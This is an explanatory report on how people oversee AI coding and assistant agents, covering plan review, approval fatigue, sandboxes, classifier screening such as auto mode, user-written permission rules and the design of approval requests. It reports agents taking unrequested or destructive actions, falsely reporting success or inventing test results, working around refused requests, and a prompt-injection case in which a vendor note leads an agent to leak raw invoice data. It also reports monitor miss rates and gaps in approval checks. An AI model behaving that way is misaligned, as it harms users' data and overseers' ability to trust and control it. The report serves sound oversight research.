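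*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which thirteen people at an industry research lab had to repair plans that could contain errors in order to reach the right answer. Ten inspected the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. Both groups ended up alternating between edits and runs. As participants tired, they accepted plausible outputs that they would have verified earlier in the session. More advanced editing tools reduced the effort but led to slightly worse plans.

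He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a model revises a faulty plan for solving a maths problem after feedback. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the revised plans led to the right answer, compared with 55% when it rewrote only the selected part without seeing the rest. This is a reason to reread a plan after the agent corrects it, even if the correction was small. The planner was GPT-4o, so a current model would probably do better.

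Cocoa, a document editor for scientists, lets people review both the plan and the results as the work proceeds (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024). The agent proposes a plan inside the document, and the person can assign each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run one step, correct its output and change the remaining steps before continuing. A researcher might let the agent search for papers, then remove the irrelevant ones before asking for a summary, so that a bad search doesn't spoil the later steps.

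Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat interface to the same agent in a study of 16 researchers. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, but ratings of ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their Cocoa plans. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% with the chat, and spent more of it correcting the output or doing steps themselves. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a move from passive reading to active involvement. It could also mean that participants checked less, and the study didn't measure how many errors they found.

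When seven of the researchers used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more of the steps for themselves than they had in the lab. One often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main innovation, saying "I don't trust the agent" with something nobody had done before.

The largest improvement comes from a test with a simulated user instead of real people. Mozannar and colleagues had Magentic-UI answer 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. It answered 30% correctly by itself and 52% with help from a second AI model playing a user who knew how a human had solved each question. The simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer when the agent gave none, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from reviewing plans.

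### Why a 39% rejection rate is weak evidence

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, because people see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, and it covers something they have an opinion on. A permission request may interrupt other work and involve a command they barely recognise. People are also unlikely to reject so many plans by reflex.

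However, people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have just thought of an extra requirement, so a rejection doesn't always mean they found an error. In the Magentic-UI study, people who edited plans usually did so to add personal preferences. People can also edit plans and still miss errors. In the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, but few of them corrected the currency task.

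The two percentages also depend on how often plans and permission requests deserve rejection, and those rates differ. If 1% of permission requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects only that 1%. If half of all plans have a serious flaw, a reviewer who rejects 39% of plans misses at least 22% of the flawed ones. The figures also don't show that people object more often to plans over a whole session. A session with one plan and 13 permission requests would average 0.39 rejections of each type.

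Measuring how often reviewers catch errors in plans would require planting errors and counting how many reviewers reject the plans for the right reason. Anthropic's figures show only that people often ask for a different plan.

### When five minutes of reading pays off

Plan review can save time even when it misses some misunderstandings. Suppose a plan takes 5 minutes to read and a result takes 30 minutes to check. The agent misunderstands 30% of its tasks at the start, and plan review catches two thirds of these misunderstandings. Suppose also that result review catches every misunderstanding that reaches it, and that one corrected rerun always fixes the problem.

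Someone who reviews only results spends 30 minutes on each task and another 30 minutes on each of the three in ten that need a rerun. The average is 30 + 0.3 × 30 = 39 minutes per task.

Someone who also reviews plans spends 5 minutes on each plan and reads a corrected plan in 20% of tasks, which adds 1 minute on average. Checking the result takes 30 minutes. 10% of tasks still need a rerun and a second check, which adds an average of 3 minutes. The total is 5 + 1 + 30 + 3 = 39 minutes per task, the same as for someone who reviews only results.

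Small changes to the assumptions tip the balance:

| Change to the example | Results only | Plans and results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 min | 39 min |
| The result takes 60 minutes to check | 78 min | 72 min |
| Only 10% of tasks begin with a misunderstanding | 33 min | 36 min |
| Plan review catches one third of misunderstandings | 39 min | 41.5 min |
| The plan takes 10 minutes to read | 39 min | 45 min |
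| Editing spoils one in 20 of the sound plans, each needing a rerun | 39 min | 40 min |
| A one-minute question replaces the plan and catches as many misunderstandings | 39 min | 34 min |

Most of these rows follow a general rule. If plan review catches a misunderstanding in a share *q* of all tasks, it saves time when checking the result takes more than 1 + 1/*q* times as long as reading the plan. That is more than six times as long when *q* is 0.2, as in the example, and more than 11 times when *q* is 0.1. Reading a long plan for a short job is therefore a poor use of a reviewer's time. The option in the last row is the most attractive, and the Excel users' behaviour suggests it is realistic, at least when the agent knows what to ask.

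Reviewing plans can save machine time by reducing the number of runs. In 100 tasks, the person who reviews only results needs 130 runs, and the person who also reviews plans needs 110. If each run includes three hours of training, plan review saves 60 hours, which could justify it even when it takes the reviewer slightly longer.

The calculation so far assumes that result review catches every misunderstanding. If it catches only half, reviewing results alone takes 34.5 minutes per task and leaves 15 wrong results in every 100. Adding plan review raises the time to 37.5 minutes and reduces the wrong results to five. Over 100 tasks, the extra three minutes per task prevent ten wrong results, or one for every additional half hour. A comparison based only on time would favor dropping plan review because it would leave out these prevented errors.

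The opposite mistake is to check the result less carefully because the plan was approved. If the researcher felt reassured by the plan and spent 15 minutes on the result instead of 30, her average would fall to 22.5 minutes. That would look like a success, but she would have saved the time by shortening the only review in which she could have noticed the batch size.

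## How can the number of approval requests be cut safely?

The researcher may have to answer dozens of approval requests between accepting a plan and reviewing the result. Suppose that while fixing the email sorter, her agent asks to delete the results of the old training run because the disk is nearly full. She should refuse, because she needs those results for her comparison. But the request arrives among forty others to edit files, run tests and start the training, nearly all of which she should allow.

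Products reduce the number of approval requests by batching similar ones, following standing rules, confining the agent to a sandbox, asking for approval of a whole plan, or screening actions automatically. Combining a sandbox with automated screening has the best evidence, although most of it comes from companies that sell both. Nobody seems to have tested batching directly. In the one experiment on user-written rules, more unrequested actions got through than with case-by-case approval.

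### What approval fatigue does to the catch rate

The 3% rejection rate among Claude Code's users is weak evidence of inattention because most approval requests are harmless. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are more telling. According to Anthropic, by 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 user reports, found that some users accept the risk of skipping these checks because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session.

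Sending a reviewer fewer requests can, in theory, stop more dangerous actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests. Each request after that lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests, a dangerous action that arrives as the 50th has an even chance of getting through. When a filter sent this reviewer all 125 of an agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including those the filter had let pass without review. The result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, and no people took part, so the size of the benefit depends on how real reviewers behave.

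In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment comparing human approval decisions with those of auto mode, its automated screening for Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

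The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Letting either one stop a command would therefore have blocked 943, six more than auto mode alone.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands early on. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, so a rest helps a great deal. If real reviewers start at 17%, cutting requests alone would help much less.

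Some of those early misses may come from the test setting. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing there was worth protecting. Someone with access to a real customer database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for this experiment, and a tester or classifier that refused every request would have scored 100%.

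Anthropic had an interest in the result too. It used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and it reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", and its classifier presumably recognises that kind best. The gap is so wide that people would probably still do worse than the classifier in a more realistic test, but neither percentage is a good estimate for experienced developers working on their own projects.

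### Batches, rules, sandboxes and plans

The table shows what could happen to two of the agent's actions under each design. Deleting the old results is dangerous in the ordinary sense, while halving the batch size harms only the comparison.

| Design | Deleting the old results | Halving the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| **Batching** | One line in a list of file changes | Another line in the same list |
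| **Standing rule allowing any Python command** | No request if the agent deletes them with a Python script | No request if a script makes the change |
| **Sandbox around the project folder** | No request if the results are in the folder | No request |
| **Approval of the whole plan** | No request, and probably not in the plan | No request, and not in the plan |
| **Automated screening (auto mode)** | The classifier should block it | No request and no check by the classifier |

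Without any of these designs, Claude Code would have asked before each action. The researcher might well have approved the change from 64 to 32 without reading the request, but she would have had a chance to notice it. All five designs make her less likely to notice the change, and four of them remove the request altogether.

Batching puts several related actions into one request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products ask people to approve actions while the agent runs, but the survey's only example of batching is IsolateGPT, a research system. No experiment appears to have compared batched requests with separate ones.

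Batching approval requests probably helps more if people are tired by interruptions than if they are tired by judging the actions. A single list of twelve file changes interrupts the researcher once instead of twelve times, but she still has to judge each change, and if she skims only the first few lines, she may approve a deletion in line nine. A cautious version would batch only actions that she can undo, such as edits under version control, and request approval for the deletion separately. It would also let her refuse one item without refusing the rest.

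With a standing rule, a person decides future requests in advance. People often create one by clicking "always allow" on a request, after which they no longer see any command that matches. Wang and colleagues point out that each click widens what the agent may do. They found only two products that support narrowing it again, OpenClaw and Cursor, the latter through its administrator settings.

Many rules cover far more than their owners probably intended. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule meant for running tests also lets the agent delete files.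 *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let Codex start another Codex session with its safeguards off.

Narrower rules let fewer actions run without review. OpenAI recommends allowing specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of everything that begins with "python". Tools could also be more careful about suggesting rules. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since these may reflect fatigue. If the researcher has clicked "allow" ten times without reading, a rule based on those clicks would automatically approve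 more requests of a kind she never checked.

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so the agent needs to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which commands can change files only in the current folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces these limits on commands and any programs they start. If a command needs to go further, the person gets a request. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer requests with this sandbox. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives overly broad rules as a reason for building a sandbox, because allowing even a harmless-looking command such as "find" could give the agent more permissions than intended.

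The researcher no longer sees what the agent does inside the boundary, which here contains her whole experiment. If the old results are in the project folder, the agent can delete them without asking. She could move them out so that a command to delete them would trigger a request. The boundary may also have gaps. Anthropic notes that its sandbox for commands doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in file tools or its connections to outside services, and that an agent in any sandbox can still change the project if it has write access to the folder.

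Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one. Wang and colleagues cite Devin, which asks users to approve its plan and later its pull request. People push back on plans more often than on single actions. But as with the crash, the researcher would not learn of the full disk until the pull request, after the old results were gone.

### How auto mode screens actions

Automated screening lets a model make decisions that would otherwise go to a person. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026 and began extending this to most of its Claude apps in late October. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

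- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because people can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

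The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. If that decision is also to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

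In March 2026 Anthropic published test results for each stage. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something harmful that went beyond its instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick check alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

If agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the quick check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. With both stages, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions and miss nearly two dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore accepts roughly one more missed dangerous action in exchange for about 810 fewer false alarms.

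That tradeoff may still be worthwhile, because false alarms can bring the approval requests back. In a session of 200 actions, the quick check alone would block about 17 harmless ones, close to the limit of 20 blocks at which Claude Code starts asking the person again. With both stages, the average is less than one, and the agent usually only has to try again after a block.

The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since revised the classifier, and current rates may be lower.

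Missing 17% is a large improvement over having all checks turned off, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use) themselves.

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex combines screening with a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have required 720 requests instead of three. In a separate test on invented cases of agents going too far, the reviewer refused 90.3%. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox,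 so it would not have protected results kept in the project folder.

With this kind of screening, people may also not learn about some actions the system refused. In OpenAI's example, they heard about only three of the seven. If auto mode blocked the deletion and the agent freed up space some other way, the researcher might never find out what it had tried to do. Her results would be safe, but she would miss a sign that the agent didn't understand why she needed them. She could see the blocked actions in a list at the end of the session, which wouldn't interrupt the work.

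In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to request approval frequently or to rely on automated review that gave users little information or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by its permission settings, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance.

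Some companies combine the two approaches by requiring human approval for certain actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This figure measures the effort saved but doesn't show whether the agents did less harm.

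### Harm in everyday use

Anthropic has also tried to measure that, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

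These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of all sessions that its systems flagged, so they don't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Suppose the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. The ranking reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely as manual sessions to be flagged. If they are less likely than manual sessions to be flagged, auto mode's advantage is larger than the percentages suggest.

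Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. If many people did what the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions would include more work on production systems, where a mistake can do the most damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at preventing it. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give them more chances to go wrong and bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A fairer test would assign the modes at random and count harm in all sessions.

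### When people write the rules themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared complete permission designs. The 113 participants lived in the US and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

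One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had sorted actions beforehand into those that could run automatically and those that needed a person's approval. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

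| | Case by case | Automated screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests per person** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Time, including writing rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| **Unrequested actions blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action** | 40% | 46% | 67% |

User-written rules reduced the number of requests by about two fifths compared with case-by-case approval, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. The gap between user-written rules and automated screening was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

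The main reason is that participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the unrequested actions back to them for approval during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under a permissive rule. Even for private information, only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", which would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones. Participants couldn't have known that, because they wrote the rules before seeing the actions.

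It is less clear why this group approved so much when asked. The strictest people may have already blocked actions with "never" rules, so that the remaining requests went to more permissive people, but this can't explain the whole difference. Suppose the group would otherwise have approved 40% of the unrequested actions, like the people who decided case by case. Even if they would have refused every action that the rules settled, they would have approved about 50% of the remaining requests, not 67%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already made the dangerous decisions, but Yan's experiment can't test this.

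Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier answers. Before the task, they had answered questions about examples much like the actions to come. In 56 cases, the assistant later asked a participant about an unrequested action to which that participant had answered "never", and 24 of these were approved. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling in control.

Blocking an unrequested action isn't quite the same as catching an error. In the rules group, all 31 people who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight allowed it, and they may have found it helpful. The day was also simulated, with no real money or messages at stake, and the whole session lasted about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Late in the study, Yan added participants to the rules group only, but the result was similar without them.

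In the automated screening group, a useful comparison with auto mode, the model picked out all seven unrequested actions but passed them to people, who approved nearly half. Receiving 10 requests instead of 18 didn't make them noticeably more careful. If the model had blocked everything it picked out, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the tasks required, including a ride to the airport. Blocking outright suits coding agents better, since they can often reach the same goal another way.

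Before people choose an "ask me first" rule, Yan suggests showing them which actions they would have to approve and offering narrower rules, such as one for a particular recipient. Blocking an action outright is most useful when the person already knows they would refuse it. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro, for example, block the most dangerous commands in their settings, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and let auto mode decide whether to allow the rest. The researcher could make the old results read-only before the session starts. The agent would then have to find disk space elsewhere, even if she was tired by the fortieth request.

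## What must an approval request show?

However well a team cuts the number of approval requests, some will still reach a person, and that person needs enough information to judge them. Suppose the disk is nearly full and the researcher's agent asks to run this command:

`python3 prepare_run.py`

From this she can see that Python will run the instructions in a file called prepare_run.py, but not what those instructions are. The same command might create an empty folder for the new results or delete the old results first. The script may also start other scripts or read the name of a folder from a settings file. Even if she ran it safely last week, the agent may have edited it since. To find out which files will change, she would have to open the script and follow everything it calls.

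A good approval request would tell the user what the action will do to her files, whether it fits her instructions and whether she can undo it, so that she doesn't have to work this out herself. In the most direct test so far, people approved 55% of unsafe actions with a conventional prompt and 24% with a much more detailed one, but they took about twice as long to decide with the detailed prompt.

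### Four descriptions of one action

Suppose the script does delete the old results. Suppose also that the agent deleted a backup of them earlier in the session, which the researcher allowed because the originals were still there.

| The request shows | What the researcher reads | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| **The command** | `python3 prepare_run.py` | That it deletes anything |
| **The agent's explanation** | "Frees disk space so that training can start" | Which files it deletes |
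| **The predicted effects** | "Deletes 14 files in the old results folder" | That the backup is gone too |
| **The consequence of the whole sequence** | "Deletes the last copy of the old results" | Errors in the prediction |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's prompt shows what the agent is about to do, followed by the user's options. But a user may not be able to tell from a shell command what it will change. GitHub (2026) announced an experimental VS Code feature that adds an AI-generated risk level and a short safety explanation to requests to run terminal commands. This could help with a cryptic command, provided that the model has read any script the command runs as well as the command itself.

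The agent's own explanation is the easiest thing to add and probably the least reliable, since an agent that misunderstands the task will explain its action in terms of that misunderstanding. A fluent explanation may also make a bad action look better. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to questions. Model-written arguments for the answers raised the average rating of wrong answers and lowered that of correct ones. This is only indirect evidence about approval requests, because judging an answer is quite different from judging a command.

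### Approvals in 290 reports of file damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 agent products and come mostly from GitHub issues. Some describe actual damage, and others describe security flaws or demonstrated attacks.

The analysis lists problems with users' review of actions as a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. At least six reports involve both problems. One uninformative request was to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

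Long commands can be just as hard to judge. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, Codex requested approval for a line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and then searched for both the old and new words. Codex could have described the effect in a short sentence.

Uninformative requests appeared in 31 reports, about 11% of the total, so better wording could have helped directly in at most those cases. In many of the others, nobody saw a request. Clearer requests might have persuaded some of those users to keep approvals on, but the reports can't show that. They also can't show how often people approve harmful actions, because someone who approves an unclear request and loses nothing has no reason to report it.

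The analysis gives a good reason not to rely on the agent's account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where the agent's reaction to the harm is known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results.

### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues asked their 18 interviewees how they handle approval requests, and put similar questions to 107 of their 115 survey respondents. Of the 107, who could give more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter focus on the command or title.

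Checking the file named in the researcher's request would be misleading, because the request names only the script, which isn't what she stands to lose.

The practitioners' other habits are sensible, but they depend on information that the command `python3 prepare_run.py` doesn't contain. 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 69% said they are less likely to allow deletions, and 67% said they are less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task. These are self-reports, and people who say they read carefully may still miss a lot.

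In the interviews, people also considered whether they could undo an action. One was wary of deletions and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether and how the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult or impossible. They don't report what percentage of survey respondents wanted this information.

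The interviewee who was wary of deletions had also refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest separate options for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. If the researcher refuses only the script, the agent might reasonably try deleting the same files with another command, so she should also be able to tell it to leave the old results alone.

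### When "you can undo this" is true

Deciding whether someone can undo an action is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The person or agent responsible can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

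A deleted file with a complete backup can meet all three. A message sent to a customer fails the last one, because the customer can still remember it after it is deleted. Some actions can be compensated for but not undone. A refund, for example, returns the money but may not reverse the purchase's other effects.

Undoing an action can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested a case in which an agent edited a file and someone else then edited the same file. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed both edits. Merging the versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. A request should therefore show how to undo the action and what else undoing it would change.

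Products can't simply copy information about whether an action can be reversed from the tools that agents use. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and come with hints about whether they only read data or might destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into levels of reversibility and compared them with the levels in their own registry. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools. The registry isn't fully reliable either. Its labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and when one of the paper's two authors reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts.

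A reversible action can still spoil the researcher's work. If an agent asks to halve the batch size, it could truthfully tell her that she can undo the change, since it affects one line under version control. That might reassure her about a change that makes her comparison useless, so the agent would also need to tell her that the new accuracy won't be comparable with the old one.

### A test of showing consequences

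*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when a request states the combined consequence of several steps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has little reason to refuse.

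The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. Half of the requests were legitimate and half would have broken the user's instructions.

The conventional prompt had a short description of the action. Another version added the exact details of the tool call. The chronological log also included the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order. The consequence view rearranged the same facts. It quoted the instructions, showed the exact action, and included a two-sentence explanation, linked to the events behind it, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The person then had to decide whether the action broke the rules.

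| | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional prompt** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| **Exact details** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| **Chronological log** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| **Consequence view** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The comparison between the log and the consequence view is the most careful one, because it isolates the effect of how the facts are arranged. After adjustment for differences such as task type, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence view than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher, with an interval from 4.1 points lower to 14.8 points higher. The consequence view saved about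 five seconds, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Participants found the two versions about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. Replacing the conventional prompt with the log lowered them by 22.5 points, and rearranging the log lowered them by another 8.3 before adjustment. The case for showing the instructions and the earlier steps is therefore stronger than the case for any particular layout. The consequence view also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

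A clear description of the action may not be enough. In Yan's experiment, every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who decided case by case still approved 40% of the unrequested actions. Some of these people may have wanted the actions, but quoting the original instructions in the request would at least remind people what they had asked for.

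### Rewriting the request

The raw request to the researcher might consist of the command, the explanation "Frees disk space so that training can start", and buttons for allowing or refusing it. Suppose she had told the agent to keep the old run for comparison. A better request could look like this:

| | Permanently delete the last copy of the old run? |
|---|---|
| **Your instruction** | "Fix the overlap and rerun the experiment. Keep the old run for comparison." |
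| **Effect** | Deletes 14 files (38 GB), including the trained model and its log. The agent deleted the backup at 14:10. |
| **Scope** | A trial on a copy changed no other files. Unknown: whether the script contacts other computers. |
| **Undo** | Not possible. The files are not under version control, and no backup remains. |
| **Alternatives** | Delete 41 GB of downloaded files that the agent can fetch again, or move the old run to the shared drive. |
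| **Choices** | Allow once / Refuse this command / Refuse any deletion of old results |

The system, rather than the agent, should supply most of the request. It can copy the instruction from the conversation, get the list of files from the trial and find the earlier deletion in its own log. The agent can suggest the alternatives, because choosing one would only lead it to propose a different action. Approval should apply only to the exact action shown, so if the script changes after the reviewer has read the request, the system should ask again.

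### The cost of a fuller request

People who are tired of approval requests may not welcome longer ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the consequence view than with the conventional prompt. Suppose that is the average difference over 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, and that people approve the same shares of legitimate and unsafe requests as in the study. With the consequence view, they would spend an extra 4.7 hours, stop about three more unsafe actions, and refuse about 140 legitimate requests instead of about 80.

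That is not worthwhile for routine edits. But if automated screening settled most of the requests and left only 50 for a person to review, including all ten unsafe ones, the extra reading would take about 14 minutes and still stop about three more unsafe actions. Fuller requests therefore make most sense when there are few of them. The actual benefit could be smaller, because people may read less carefully when only one request in five or one in 100 is unsafe than when half are. Putting the most serious consequence in the heading, as in the rewritten request, would let the researcher refuse without reading the rest.

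A wrong prediction is more serious, because the researcher might have opened the script if she hadn't read in the request that it was harmless. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could make people rely on it too much, but they didn't test this, as all the statements in their experiment were correct. When they tested the software meant to produce these statements, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless cases.

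Effects on other programs are especially hard to predict. A trial of the researcher's script could list the files it deletes but might not reveal that a colleague's program reads those files every night. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast which parts of a larger system a code change would break. The model scored 0.571 on a measure that combines missed breakages and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Following the recorded dependencies between the parts scored 0.431. That method worked better for recorded connections, but the trained model found some breakages that came from unrecorded ones. The study used small models and artificial systems, so better forecasts are probably possible.

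For changes to files, a system can avoid much of the guesswork by running the command first and holding back its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that keeps an agent's changes from the real files until the user has seen a list of them and accepted it. In 11 tests with commands that did hidden damage, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, including the deletion of a source folder after a deployment. A user could still have rejected those changes, but no people took part in the tests, so it is unknown how many would have.

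Holding back changes doesn't work for every action. Once an agent has read a password or sent a message, rejecting the action can't undo it, so the person still has to decide beforehand, based on a prediction.

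## When should a running agent call for a person?

Some decisions come up while the researcher is doing other work. Suppose the training for the email sorter crashes at 2:10 pm, while she is writing a paper. She would normally check on the agent at 2:50. The agent could alert her at once, or it could halve the batch size and leave her a note.

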